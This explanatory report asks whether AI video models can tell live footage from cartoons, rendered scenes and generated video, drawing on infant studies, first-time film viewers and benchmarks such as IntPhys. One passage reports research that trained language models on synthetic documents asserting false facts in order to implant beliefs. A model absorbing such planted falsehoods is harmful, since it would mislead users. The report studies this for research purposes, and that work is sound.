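# Whether AI systems find video and animation as hard to interpret as people do, and how they go wrong

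## The question and the concepts it needs

AI systems learn about the physical world from video, and many use video to steer robots, answer questions about clips or produce new footage. The video they learn from includes live footage (video from a camera pointed at real events), edited films, cartoons, computer graphics and clips made by other AI systems. Adults who grew up with screens can easily tell these kinds of video apart. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can do the same, whether they treat artificial video like live footage, and when they mistake a picture of a thing for the thing itself.

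One clip shows what the sorting involves. In it, a ball leaves someone's hand, rises to about head height, and stays there.

If a camera recorded this in a real room, the viewer has to explain why the ball doesn't fall. A thread, a magnet or a jet of air may be holding it up, or the recording may have frozen, or someone may have tampered with it. In a cartoon, the viewer doesn't need to look for such an explanation. The animator may have left the ball in the air as a joke, and a viewer who knows cartoons half expects it to drop when a character notices. That viewer should not conclude anything about real balls from the scene.

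If the same clip plays on a television and a second camera films the room, the new footage contains two scenes with different rules. The television is a solid object that would fall if pushed off its stand, while the ball is a patch of light on the screen, with no weight or depth, that nobody in the room can catch. A depiction is a picture, screen image or film that shows a thing without being that thing. The viewer has to find the edge of the depiction, apply different expectations inside and outside it, and also work out whether the television is showing the news or a cartoon.

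The clip could now also come from an AI system. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) measured how balls fall in AI-made clips and found that they fell too slowly with every model tested. When the researchers cut the clips to one second, the ball sometimes stayed suspended. Such a clip can look like live footage, although no thread holds the ball up and nobody intended a joke. Synthetic video is any video that does not record real events, whether an artist drew it, graphics software computed it from a 3D scene (rendered video) or an AI system produced it (generated video).

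### World models, video-language models and video generators

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how a scene will continue, and it learns to do this mostly from video. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out actions in it before they act. Their own definition also centers on actions, so a world model should predict what happens if somebody opens a door or moves an object. They suggest measuring progress by testing whether an agent can move something, leave the scene, and find it in the same place on returning.

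Some world models learn only from video. Quanta Magazine (2025) described V-JEPA, a Meta model that learned from ordinary videos and registers "surprise" at physically impossible scenes. Surprise here measures the gap between what the model predicted and what the video then showed. For the hanging ball, it should jump when the ball fails to come down.

A video-language model takes a video and a question and answers in text. If the video shows a ball staying in the air and a user asks what happens to it, the right answer is that it stays in the air, even though balls normally fall. These models have had trouble with simpler tasks. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* cites a 2025 benchmark paper that reported "near-random accuracy when distinguishing motion trajectories".

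A video generator produces video from text, an image or earlier frames. Given frames of a thrown ball up to the top of its path, it generates the frames that follow, and these are the main evidence of what it has learned about balls.

People in the field use these names loosely, and "world model" most loosely of all. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) tries to clarify them by separating the state of a scene from an observation of it. The state is a complete description of the scene, including every object and its position, velocity and properties. An observation is the part that reaches a viewer, such as the pixels of one frame. A simulator outputs states, a planner outputs actions, and a video generator, which the essay calls a renderer, outputs only observations, "what a viewer would see, not what is". World Labs argues that simulators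 matter most and sells software that it places on the simulator side, so some of the emphasis is commercial. The distinction is still sound, and it describes the problem with the ball quite well, because the same pixels could come from a ball on a thread, a drawing or a screen.

Roboticists use video generators as world models because a generated clip can show the likely result of an action before a robot tries it. *WorldPhy* (November 2026), a benchmark, tested 13 robotics world models on 300 tasks and found persistent weaknesses in contact causality (whether things move because something touched them) and support (what holds things up).

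### Why machines might find mixed video easier than people do, or harder

There is an argument that machines should find video and animation easy to interpret. Human vision evolved in a world without screens, so people watch films with a visual system that evolved for other uses. Machines have no such history. A machine receives cartoon frames and street-camera frames in the same format, as grids of numbers, and its training data includes both from the start, so cartoons should be no stranger to it than real scenes.

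The neuroscientist Jeffrey Zacks is a well-known proponent of the human half of this argument. In WashU's *Flicker* (2015), an article about his book of that name, he explains that viewers watch films with a brain that evolved to understand the real world, and that it mostly treats what is on the screen as real. But Zacks also gives reasons to doubt that this is much of a handicap. "Movies evolved to take advantage of the brains we have," he says in the same article. His best example is film cuts. In WashU's *Your Brain on Movies, Pt. 2*, he recalls being puzzled that viewers hardly notice cuts, even when they come every second or so. He explains that our eyes and brains evolved for other breaks in what they see, though not for cuts themselves.

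If filmmakers spent a century fitting their conventions to human eyes, then a machine without human eyes doesn't benefit from that work, and has to learn from examples what people understand with almost no effort.

The machine half also has a weak point, because media can all appear in the training data without being equally common there, and the proportions seem to matter. *PhysicsMind* (2026) compared rendered and real videos of matching tabletop scenes about balance. Commercial video-language models did better on the real videos, while video generators often did better on the rendered ones. If all media were equally ordinary to a machine, neither gap should appear. *PhysicsMind* suggests that the video-language models did better on real videos because web imagery resembles real tabletops more than it resembles stylized renders. That explanation fits the basic idea that machines find easy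 what they have seen often, but not the conclusion that they should find everything easy.

The opposing argument is that a machine that has only ever had recordings has nothing to check them against, whereas a person who misjudges a film can walk out of the cinema and handle a ball. The technology blog TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) makes almost the same argument, that a person can correct an internal model against an external reality, while a generated world "has no ground truth to check against".

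Motamed, Culp and colleagues, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, set out a more careful version, which they attribute to sceptics in general. It has two parts:

- Watching is passive. A child with a toy can intervene and see what changes, but a model that only watches has to separate causes from mere correlations without ever running an experiment.
- Video models arguably experience a different world to begin with, a digital one, so realistic output may need nothing more than common patterns copied from a vast amount of training data.

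They also present the opposing argument, that it is hard to predict the next frame without some grasp of how objects move or that things fall down. Language models learn from a task that is equally simple to state, and have become impressively good at handling text.

To test this, they filmed 66 physical scenarios, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles and in two takes each. The generators received the first three seconds, or a single frame, and continued the video for five seconds. A score of 100% meant that the continuation matched reality as closely as two takes of the same event match each other. The best model reached 29.5%, and how realistic a model's videos looked had no relation to how well it scored. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. The finding that a video can look realistic and still get the physics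 wrong is more likely to hold for newer models, and the *WorldPhy* results are consistent with it.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error), makes a related argument about text models in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that language models learn what a person would say but have no way to find out what the right thing to say was. Patel objects that a model in training predicts the next word and then adjusts to the word that actually came. Sutton replies that predicting the next word is not predicting how the world will respond.

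Sutton names one case where ground truth exists, which is when "you predict and then you see what happens". A video predictor does this with every frame, so his position is less hostile to video prediction than it sounds. But the next frame only corrects a prediction about the recording. If the recording is a cartoon, the predictor gets prompt and accurate feedback about cartoons rather than about the real world.

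Another reply to the sceptics draws on Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Quanta Magazine reports an MIT team's claim that very different AI models, exposed only to data, are beginning to converge on a shared representation of the world behind the data. If the team is right, recordings carry more information about reality than the sceptics allow. But convergence would not settle this report's question, because two models could agree perfectly on how balls behave in cartoons.

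So the disagreement is fairly narrow. A model trained on videos of a million balls falling and a few thousand hanging in midair can compare them, which gives it plenty of evidence that there are two kinds of video. But the frames alone can at most separate the two kinds. Captions, conversation or a robot arm could provide the information needed to tell which kind shows reality.

### How a predictor could keep its sources apart

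The division needs no labels. Let *s* stand for the source of a clip, for instance animation or live footage. An ideal predictor then computes

p(next | past) = Σₛ p(s | past) × p(next | past, s)

The left side is the probability of what comes next, given the frames so far. The sum runs over all sources. For each source s, p(s | past) is the probability that the clip comes from s, given the frames so far, and p(next | past, s) is the probability of the next event if it does. The predictor makes a separate prediction for each source and weights it by how likely that source is.

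Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose there are only two sources, with these properties:

| | Animated clips | Live clips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all clips | 5% | 95% |
| Outlined shapes in flat colour | 90% | 0.1% |
| Photorealistic look | 2% | 99.9% |
| A ball hangs in the air | 20% | 0.01% |

The other 8% of animated clips look different. Suppose also that, within each source, a clip's look is unrelated to whether a ball hangs.

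If 5,000 of 100,000 clips are animated and the other 95,000 are live, a predictor that ignored each clip's source would find a hanging ball in about 1,010 of them and give every clip the same 1% chance of containing one. That estimate is far too low for the animated clips and far too high for the live ones.

The ideal predictor uses a clip's style to estimate whether it is animated. Outlined flat colour appears in 4,500 animated clips and 95 live ones, so a clip with that look is animated with a probability of 4,500 / 4,595, or 98%. About 900 of those 4,595 clips contain a hanging ball. The predictor therefore gives hanging a probability of about 20%, so a hanging ball is not very surprising.

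The photorealistic look appears in 100 animated clips and 94,905 live ones, so a clip with that look has only a 0.1% probability of being animated. A ball hangs in 20 of those animated clips and in between 9 and 10 of the live ones, or roughly 29.5 of the 95,005 clips (0.03%). If the ball does hang, the probability of animation rises from 0.1% to 68%, because 20 of those 29.5 clips are animated.

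After that leap, a second ball thrown up in the same clip has about a 14% chance of hanging, up from 0.03% at the start, assuming the first ball is informative about the second only through the source. The predictor now puts most of its weight on cartoon rules, midway through a clip that looks real. If it had to name the more likely source, it would call every photorealistic clip with a hanging ball animated, and it would be wrong about the roughly one-third that are live. Good reasoning from thin evidence produces some mistakes like this, so a mistake alone does not show that a system reasons badly.

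Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used this formula in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Instead of a source, they have a hidden "concept" that runs through a document, such as the usual order of a short biography (name, nationality, occupation). They proved that the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, provided each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away. The proof assumes a predictor that fits its training data exactly, and data from a simple statistical process. They also trained small neural networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks learned from examples in the prompt.

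Real models may not behave like the ideal reasoner described so far. The clearest warning again comes from text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models on synthetic documents that presented false claims as true, for example that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. In one variant, they put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and false. An ideal reasoner would assign such documents to a source called "fabrications" and not change its beliefs about the world. The notice did weaken the models' acceptance of egregious claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but it had little or no effect on more plausible claims, and after training the models still answered as if these were true. Yet when the researchers asked whether the text was trustworthy, the same models could easily recognise the notice and tell that the document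 was false.

Slocum and colleagues found one change that did prevent the absorption. They trained a model on conversations in which an instruction told it to pretend that the false claims were true. When they removed the instruction and questioned the model normally, it no longer asserted the claims. They guess that the training changed a role the model was playing and not its ordinary answers. Adding the same instruction to documents instead of conversations worked less completely. So a model may have the information it needs to keep fiction separate and still fail to use it during training. Extending this to a model that watches cartoons is a plausible guess by analogy.

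Finished models have a similar difficulty with text they are given. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave language models two sources, told them to ignore the unreliable one, and had them write a summary. The instructions said which source to trust, so the models did not have to infer it. When the unreliable source was fan fiction, it still influenced 6.7% of summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when the other source was Encyclopedia Britannica, and 56.2% of summaries by OpenAI's o3 when the other source was the New York Times. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

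### Five errors

A system that handles mixed video can go wrong in at least five ways, and the hanging ball can illustrate each.

1. It takes a depiction for a present object. A robot reaches out to catch the ball on the television.
2. It takes fabricated video for a record. Somebody generates a photorealistic clip of the ball, and the system reports that a ball really hung in the air in that room.
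3. It takes a true record for fabrication. The ball hung from a thread too thin to see, and the system calls the clip AI-made.
4. It lets expectation override unusual content. The clip plainly shows the ball in mid-air to the end, and the system answers that the ball fell.
5. It carries the rules of fiction into predictions about reality. It has learned from cartoons that balls may hang, and it gives a ball in a real room a fair chance of doing so.

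The formula as it stands cannot represent the robot's mistake, because it assigns a single source to the whole clip. A filmed room with a television in it needs a separate judgement for each region of the image. The formula can represent credulity and undue suspicion, which are wrong weights in opposite directions. A system can usually reduce one of these errors by increasing the other. For example, a detector that calls every clip fake will never miss a fabrication.

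The answer that the ball "fell" is a failure of grounding, which is the degree to which a model's answers depend on what the video shows rather than on what usually happens. Ordinary clips are poor tests of grounding. When a ball goes up and comes down, a model can give the right answer without using the video, so only an unusual clip can reveal whether it did. Even a perfectly grounded model can't be relied on to detect forgery, because describing a fabricated clip accurately is a separate task from judging whether the events in it took place.

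## People who are new to pictures and film

To make sense of the clip of the hanging ball, people have to recognise the ball, know that it is only an image, and judge whether a real ball ever did this. Infants have only some of these three skills, and adults who have never seen a film also lack some, so psychologists have tested both groups.

### Recognising what is shown

Babies recognize things in pictures early and seem to need little teaching to do so. *Cross-Contextual Variability in Children’s Early Understanding of Visual Media* (Zhu, Kilonzo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments, most of which tested children in rich Western countries. Three-month-olds can tell a photograph of a smiling face from one of a frowning face. In another experiment, five-month-olds who had got used to a real doll preferred a photograph of a new doll to one of the familiar doll, which suggests that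 they recognized the familiar doll in its photograph.

In a test described in *Picturing objects in infancy*, thirty-one nine-month-olds saw a photograph of an object and could then reach for that object or a different one. When both were visible, they reached more for the different one, presumably because the photograph had made the first one familiar. Black-and-white photographs worked as well as colour ones.

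The psychologists Hochberg and Brooks reported in 1962 that they had kept their own child away from pictures until he was 19 months old. When he was then shown photographs and line drawings, he could name the objects in them straight away. The study involved only one child, and Zhu and colleagues also cite a contrary anecdote from a Maasai man who grew up in rural Tanzania and recalled that the first drawing of a person he saw at school looked to him like scratches on a page.

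Experiments suggest that drawings are harder to recognize than realistic pictures. Three-year-olds can match a black-and-white line drawing to the right object, but children aged two and two and a half fail. From about age three, children also consider what the person who made the drawing meant it to be. So people need very little learning to recognize things in realistic pictures, and somewhat more for drawings that leave out most of the detail.

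### Knowing that it is only shown

In a 1998 study, the psychologist Judy DeLoache and her colleagues showed nine-month-olds a book of very realistic colour photographs. *Mindful of Symbols*, her later account, reports that every child in the first study reached out to feel, rub, pat or scratch the pictures. Some curled their fingers around a pictured toy as if to pick it up. The anthropologist Alma Gottlieb took some of the books to a remote Beng village in Ivory Coast to find out whether only American babies did this. Infants there, aged 8 to 18 months, also grasped at the photographs. At 19 months, children in the American research pointed at the pictures instead.

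Infants respond to moving images in the same way. Troseth and Pierroutsakos (2003), in *Video Verité*, showed nine-month-olds a video of objects, some still and some moving, and the infants hit at the objects on the screen and tried to grasp them. Infants of 15 and 19 months did this less, and pointed and vocalised more.

According to Zhu and colleagues, nine-month-olds grasp at colour photographs most, cartoons less and line drawings least. They conclude that realistic media may be easier to recognise but harder to understand as depictions. However, infants may grasp less at line drawings because they don't recognise the toys, rather than because they understand that the drawings are depictions.

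These infants may not believe that the toy is there. Ziemer, Plumert and Pick (2012), in *To Grasp or Not to Grasp*, gave nine-month-olds realistic photographs, coloured outlines, abstract blobs and blank pages. The infants mostly rubbed or patted whatever they were given. They grasped more at the photographs, but only 24% of them grasped only at the photographs. In a second experiment, the researchers put real objects and photographs under a glass cover so that both felt the same. The infants still grasped more at the real objects, so they must have seen a difference.

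That is good evidence against simple confusion. Zhu and colleagues add the possibility that infants know a picture is only a picture but lack the self-control to keep their hands off it. They still find no positive evidence that nine-month-olds understand what a photograph is. Infants of that age don't, for example, pick up the whole photograph, which would be a sensible thing to do with it.

An infant who grasps at a photograph feels flat paper instead of the object. This feedback probably contributes to the shift from grasping at pictures to pointing at them over the following year. But infants generally start to point at around 12 months, whether or not pictures are involved, so part of the shift may be ordinary development.

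#### Using a picture to learn about the thing

A child who has stopped grasping at a pictured toy has learned that the toy isn't there, but still has to learn that a picture can carry information about a real toy somewhere else. Researchers test this by teaching a child a new word from a picture, then offering the picture and the real object and asking for the thing by name. In one experiment, children of 18 and 24 months learned the word "whisk" from a line drawing, and nearly all of them chose the real whisk, or both the whisk and the drawing. In another study, which used colour photographs, about 75% of children aged 15 to 24 months chose the real object or both, and the rest chose only the photograph.

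Two-year-olds in urban and rural western Kenya did much worse with cartoons, and 70% chose only the cartoon. Zhu and colleagues suggest that children with less experience of pictures may come to understand them later. The Kenyan result fits that suggestion, but it can't be compared directly with the American whisk result because the Kenyan study used cartoons and the American study used line drawings.

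Video adds a further difficulty, which Troseth and DeLoache (1998) isolated in *The medium can obscure the message*. Children watched on a monitor as someone hid a toy in the next room, and then the children went in to look for it. Children of two and a half were very successful, but two-year-olds were not. Other two-year-olds who watched directly through a window did much better, and so did a group who believed they were looking through the window but were actually looking at the monitor behind it.

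The children in that last group saw the hiding on a monitor, just as the unsuccessful group did, so the two-year-olds who failed can't have done so because they didn't recognise the toy, forgot where it went, or couldn't make sense of a flat image. They failed when they knew they were watching television. A toddler may have learned, reasonably enough, that what happens on television has no bearing on the room next door. Vanderbilt University's *Toddlers have difficulty understanding relationship between video and reality* (2003) gives the example of a weathercaster standing in a downpour. An adult who sees this may change plans for the day, but a two-year-old won't understand that it is the same rain as outside the window.

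So nine-month-olds treat what they see on a screen too much as if it were in the room, while two-year-olds make the opposite mistake and treat it as having too little to do with the room. An AI system that learned to distrust all video would make the same mistake as the two-year-olds.

In a later study, published in 2003, Troseth found that experience with live video made two-year-olds better at finding the toy. Live video, unlike a broadcast, lets a child compare the picture with what is happening at that moment. It may also help to watch television with toddlers and talk them through the images, as it did in studies that Troseth cites.

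Older children can still give odd answers when an adult asks them about television. *Do young children think of television images as pictures or real objects?* (Flavell, Flavell and colleagues, 1990) reports three studies with three- and four-year-olds. The question people usually quote is whether popcorn would spill out of a televised bowl if someone turned the set upside down. Four-year-olds clearly treated the images as pictures, while three-year-olds seemed to treat them as real objects in the room.

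But three-year-olds are older than the children who found the hidden toy, and shouldn't be more confused than they were. Flavell and colleagues suggest that the younger children in their study did not clearly separate the image from the thing it shows. A child asked about "the popcorn" may answer about real popcorn rather than the picture of it. Preschoolers do better when a real object stands beside its television picture, which fits that explanation. The age at which children seem to know that television is only pictures therefore depends a good deal on how the researcher asks.

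### Adults who had never seen a film

When a child gets better at following films, it is hard to tell whether the cause is practice with films or growing up. Studying adults who have never seen a film would settle this, but few are left. The film scholar Sermin Ildirar spent years looking and found some in the mountains near Isparta in southern Turkey, where electricity had arrived only recently. *Watching Film for the First Time* (Schwan and Ildirar, 2010) compared 20 of these adults with people from the same region who had medium or high experience of film. Each person watched 14 short clips and described what they showed.

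The first-time viewers followed some cuts easily and failed at others:

| Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|
| A familiar activity with some of the time left out | A house from outside, then a room inside it |
| Two events at the same time in different places, shown in alternation | One man looking right, then another looking left |
| | An observer's view, then the view through a character's eyes |
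| | A long shot, then a close-up |

The left-hand column is surprising because skipping time and alternating between places look like the more sophisticated techniques. Schwan and Ildirar concluded that having a familiar line of action run through the clip mattered more than how closely the images resembled natural vision. A viewer who has often made tea can fill in the minutes missing from a clip of someone making it. No familiar action connects a house to a stranger sitting in a room. Birkbeck's *The art of film* quotes a typical reply to a question about the outside of the woman's house: "I have never met her before, how can I know her house?"

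When shown the two men looking in opposite directions, first-time viewers said that one man had been there and gone, and then another had appeared. This accurately describes the images. Experienced viewers see two men facing each other, which the clip never shows. Their habit of connecting separate shots can also mislead them. *Revisiting the Kuleshov Effect with First-Time Viewers* (Ildirar and Ewing, 2018) mentions a conversation between David Bowie and Marlene Dietrich in *Just a Gigolo* (1978). The audience assumed the actors were together, but they had worked in separate rooms, months apart.

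Ildirar and Ewing also tested the Soviet director Lev Kuleshov's claim that viewers see emotion in a blank face when the film cuts from it to a bowl of soup, a gravestone or a child. Experienced viewers from the region did see emotion, though they explicitly reported only sadness, and only for the gravestone. The 20 first-time viewers saw no connection between the shots.

Small additions to a film can overcome much of this difficulty. *First-time viewers' comprehension of films* (Ildirar and Schwan, 2015) reports that people new to film could connect two shots when a chain of activity continued across the cut, or when someone clearly looked towards the object in the next shot. Their understanding was still fragile, which the paper attributes to the lack of a basic notion of what a film is.

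Sound helped most. Ildirar, Levin and colleagues (2017), in *Audio Facilitates the Perception of Cinematic Continuity by First-time Viewers*, showed 20 clips to 20 first-time viewers and 20 people from the area who had watched television. The experienced group understood every clip as the filmmakers intended. The first-time viewers' results varied with the clip:

| What the clip showed | First-time viewers who linked the shots |
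|---|---|
| Two men in separate shots say hello to each other | 100% |
| A man outdoors calls a woman's name, then a woman indoors | 100% |
| A house with a donkey braying, then the donkey, silent | 100% |
| Three clips with chopping or an animal's sound running across the cut | 70–90% |
| Hens outside a house, then two women eating inside | 25% |
| A pond with a buzzing sound, then a close-up of a bee | 0% |

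The bee clip shows best what experience adds. Most people in both groups first took the buzzing for a motorbike. When the bee appeared, the experienced viewers corrected themselves ("no, no, it is a bee"). First-time viewers often still thought it was a motorbike, and some thought they had seen an enormous bee. Ildirar, Levin and colleagues suggest that experienced viewers expect someone to have arranged a film into a meaningful whole, so they think again when a shot makes no sense, while viewers without that expectation treat the noise and the bee as separate events.

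Viewers also had trouble with unfamiliar places. After watching a clip of a man walking through an American university building with columns, one first-time viewer decided the building had to be a mosque, but was puzzled that the man was whistling.

The gap between the groups is harder to interpret because the first-time viewers were older than the others (72 against 61 on average) and had even less schooling. Seven of them had also taken part in the earlier studies, though leaving them out made little difference to the results. Age might explain some of the slowness to revise a first impression. It is a poor explanation for the difficulty with the two silent men, because people of a similar age understood the scene perfectly once the men said hello.

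An older study, by Hobbs and colleagues in 1988, seems to conflict with this. Inexperienced adults in that study understood an edited story as well as an unedited one. But the story was familiar to them, and the Turkish viewers also did well with familiar events.

These results partly support Zacks's view that films fit the brains we already have. Everyday knowledge was often enough for new viewers to follow a film, but the viewers he had in mind, who hardly notice cuts, had years of practice. Practice seems to teach what everyday knowledge doesn't, which is encouraging for machines, because developers can give them as many examples to practice on as they can collect. It is less encouraging that so much of the first-time viewers' success came from knowing about tea, donkeys and greetings before they saw any film.

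### The audience that is said to have fled

None of the Turkish viewers seems to have made the infants' mistake. In the Knowledge Media Research Center's *First-time film viewers give new insights how to comprehend film* (2010), Schwan says the team found no evidence that anyone mistook film for reality. This matters because nearly every history of cinema repeats the story that an audience ran from the hall when the Lumière brothers showed a fifty-second film of a train pulling into a station.

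The film historian Martin Loiperdinger (2004) examined the story and called it cinema's founding myth. His essay has persuaded later writers, with good reason. As Movies Silently's *The Countryman and the Cinematograph (1901) A Silent Film Review* (2022) summarises it, no newspaper or police report from the time mentions a stampede. Journalists of the 1890s often described audience reactions, and there are reports of police and guards managing crowds who wanted to get in, so a stampede would probably have been recorded. Moviegoings' *Film History Essentials* (2023) adds that the earliest accounts of terrified audiences appeared decades later, and that the best-known version of the film was shot for audiences who had known moving pictures for almost two years.

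Some viewers may still have flinched, and nobody can now rule out that one or two left their seats. But flinching would be weak evidence that they mistook the film for reality, since people also flinch at horror films they know aren't real.

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass built a broader theory on responses of this kind, arguing that people automatically respond to computers, television and other media as they do to real people and places, whatever they believe. In their best-known evidence, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favorably when the rating questions appeared on that computer than when they appeared on a different one, as if out of politeness.

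The finding that people are polite to computers has not held up well. Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2002 that people were not polite to small handheld computers. In 2023, Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original experiment with desktop computers and also found no politeness. She suggests that the effect may apply only to technology that is still new to people. If so, experience changes even responses that Reeves and Nass thought were automatic. But these studies tested politeness to computers, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to moving pictures.

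### Knowing whether it really happened

Of these skills, judging what is real on television takes children longest to learn, and they are still learning it long after they stop reaching for the screen. *Children's Understanding of What is 'Real' on Television*, a review, cites Bob Hodge and David Tripp, who studied children aged 6 to 12 and concluded that "calibrating television against reality" was a major concern for them throughout those years.

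Part of understanding a film is judging whether its events could happen at all. A child who has dropped plenty of balls has good reason to doubt one that hangs in the air. It is less clear how well children apply such experience to cartoons. *Can that really happen* examines whether young viewers of a show like *SpongeBob SquarePants* know which of its events are impossible, and notes a "dearth of research" on animated cartoons. Some earlier studies used still pictures or actual events instead.

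Dropping balls doesn't help a viewer decide whether a possible event actually happened, because staged and unstaged events can look identical. For example, Moviegoings reports that the Lumières staged part of the train film to make the scene look more natural. A viewer can only learn that from outside the film, for instance from a historian, a caption or someone who was on the platform.

People who mistake a staged or AI-generated clip for a real one get feedback slowly, and often never. An infant who touches a photograph learns within a second that the object isn't there, whereas an adult can believe a false clip for life without anything going wrong. People therefore learn to judge whether clips are real mostly from what others tell them about where pictures come from, and they have to relearn some of this whenever somebody invents a new way to make pictures.

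## A model trained on real footage and tested on rendered scenes

The first-time viewers in Turkey had to make sense of films with what they knew from real life. Researchers at Meta have run a similar test on their model V-JEPA, which learned from videos of people cooking, playing sports and handling objects. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) showed it computer-rendered scenes, some physically impossible, without further training. If what the model learned from live footage carries over to synthetic video, its predictions should be less accurate for the impossible scenes than for the possible ones.

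### How V-JEPA learns and where its surprise score comes from

V-JEPA consists of an encoder and a predictor, both neural networks. The encoder turns video into a representation, a set of numbers that summarises what is in each part of a clip. The predictor estimates the numbers for parts that are missing. Training repeats five steps:

1. Take a clip of up to three seconds and divide it into small blocks.
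2. Hide large areas of the picture for the whole length of the clip.
3. Encode what is still visible, and let the predictor estimate the representation of the hidden areas.
4. Run the complete clip through a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, to get the actual representation of those areas.
5. Adjust the first encoder and the predictor to make the difference smaller.

Many other video models predict the missing pixels instead, so they have to predict details such as the exact grain of a wooden table. V-JEPA's encoder can learn to discard details that are too hard to predict. In principle this should help with rendered video, because a rendered ball and a filmed ball differ mostly in surface detail.

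After training, the same two networks can predict the future if the hidden part is simply the end of the clip. The model receives a few frames, predicts the representation of the frames that follow, and the researchers compare the prediction with what the video then showed:

surprise = ‖ predicted representation − actual representation ‖₁

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. The researchers repeat this calculation every two frames and average the results to get one score for the whole video.

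A violation-of-expectation test then compares the surprise scores of two matched videos. The method comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. In one kind of pair, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out the other side or never reappears. V-JEPA gets the pair right if the impossible video has the higher score, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

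The matching is necessary because the effect is very small. For videos about whether objects keep existing, the average surprise was 0.57 when the event was impossible and 0.56 when it was possible. Scores varied by more than that between scenes, so a busy scene where nothing odd happens can easily score higher than a plain one where a ball vanishes.

### Scores on rendered and filmed tests

Garrido and colleagues used three sets of videos:

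| Test | How the videos were made | Number of videos | V-JEPA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Rendered | About 360 | 98% |
| GRASP | Rendered | About 4,000 | 66% |
| InfLevel-lab | Filmed | About 4,000 | 62% |

A model that predicts pixels (VideoMAEv2) and two video-language models (Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro) scored only slightly better than untrained neural networks. All three models are now old, and the comparison with the video-language models is a bit uneven because they had to identify the impossible video in words. Gemini did not pick a video in 10–15% of cases, and these counted as errors.

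V-JEPA also made fewer errors than people on a larger set of IntPhys videos whose answers are not public. It chose the wrong video in fewer than 0.3% of pairs, while people recruited online had error rates between 12.5% and 30%, depending on the type of event. The gap was smaller when the model judged videos one at a time, with error rates of 19–30% against 24–38% for people. Both the model and people did worse when the impossible event happened behind an obstacle.

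So a model trained on live footage can have expectations that hold in rendered scenes. The training set may not have been purely live, because online tutorials often have intros and outros, some of which probably contain graphics. But a few such clips are unlikely to have taught the model that objects persist behind screens.

A model can score well on IntPhys by treating rendered video like live footage, because the scenes labeled possible follow everyday physics. Doing the same with a cartoon would be a mistake. A high score therefore doesn't show that V-JEPA can tell rendered video from live footage.

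#### Why the filmed test had the lowest score

V-JEPA did worst on InfLevel-lab, the only filmed set, where it should have done best if unfamiliar-looking video were the main difficulty. The main reason is how the test works. Two of its three parts, on gravity and solidity, depend on an earlier event. For example, the viewer first sees whether a cup has a bottom, and only later sees an object dropped into it. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds at a time, so when the object drops, it no longer has the information about the cup, which anyone would need to answer correctly.

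It is fairer to compare the tests on a property that all three cover, such as object permanence (objects don't appear from nowhere or vanish, even when hidden). Garrido and colleagues report that on this property a smaller V-JEPA, trained only on tutorials, scored 86% on IntPhys, 71% on GRASP and 72% on InfLevel-lab, against 51–54% for untrained networks. The score on InfLevel-lab, the filmed test, is between the scores on the two rendered tests and only one point above GRASP. The events and camera set-ups still differ, so this comparison can't rule out a small effect of realism, but there is no sign of a large one.

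On GRASP, the smaller model showed no statistically significant advantage over untrained networks on solidity, collisions or objects that change colour. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions and similar interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that the model may need to see more frames per second.

The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried different numbers of frames for the model to see before it predicts and used the number that gave the best score for each property. They did the same for the other models, and they say that the results show the best performance attainable. With the same number of frames for every property, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance. The choice had little effect on the IntPhys scores and the most effect on the GRASP scores, so the 98% on IntPhys is more reliable than the 66% on GRASP.

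#### How much footage the model needs

The tutorials came from HowTo100M, a collection of about 15 years of online video. V-JEPA still did well on IntPhys when trained on 1,289 hours of it, about 1% of the total. With 128 hours, it scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. The total amount of training was the same in each case, so the model with 128 hours went through its videos many times.

The type of footage mattered more than the amount. The model scored close to chance when trained on short clips of people performing simple actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, even though the clips focused on moving objects.

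### A harder rendered test

IntPhys 2, which Meta released in 2025, is also rendered, but with Unreal Engine, video game software that can produce realistic light and shadow. Its 1,416 videos last about ten seconds each and test the principles that objects persist, keep their form, move continuously and block one another. In every video, something is hidden for a while, by an obstacle or because the camera turns away.

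Newer video-language models still do no better than guessing on it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMRV*, tested four of them on its main set of 1,012 videos, and asked whether each event was possible:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 49.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 49.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 | 48.0% |

Giving the models descriptions of similar events, along with the physical rules that applied, raised the best score to about 54%. LLaVA-OneVision-2 hardly improved, because it called most events plausible whatever the video showed. The same four models scored 48–50% on a version of GRASP. All four are open models, and the strongest commercial models may do better.

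Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, had tested people and an earlier set of models, several of them on the original IntPhys as well. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's successor to V-JEPA, and Cosmos is a video generator from Nvidia:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85% | 49% |
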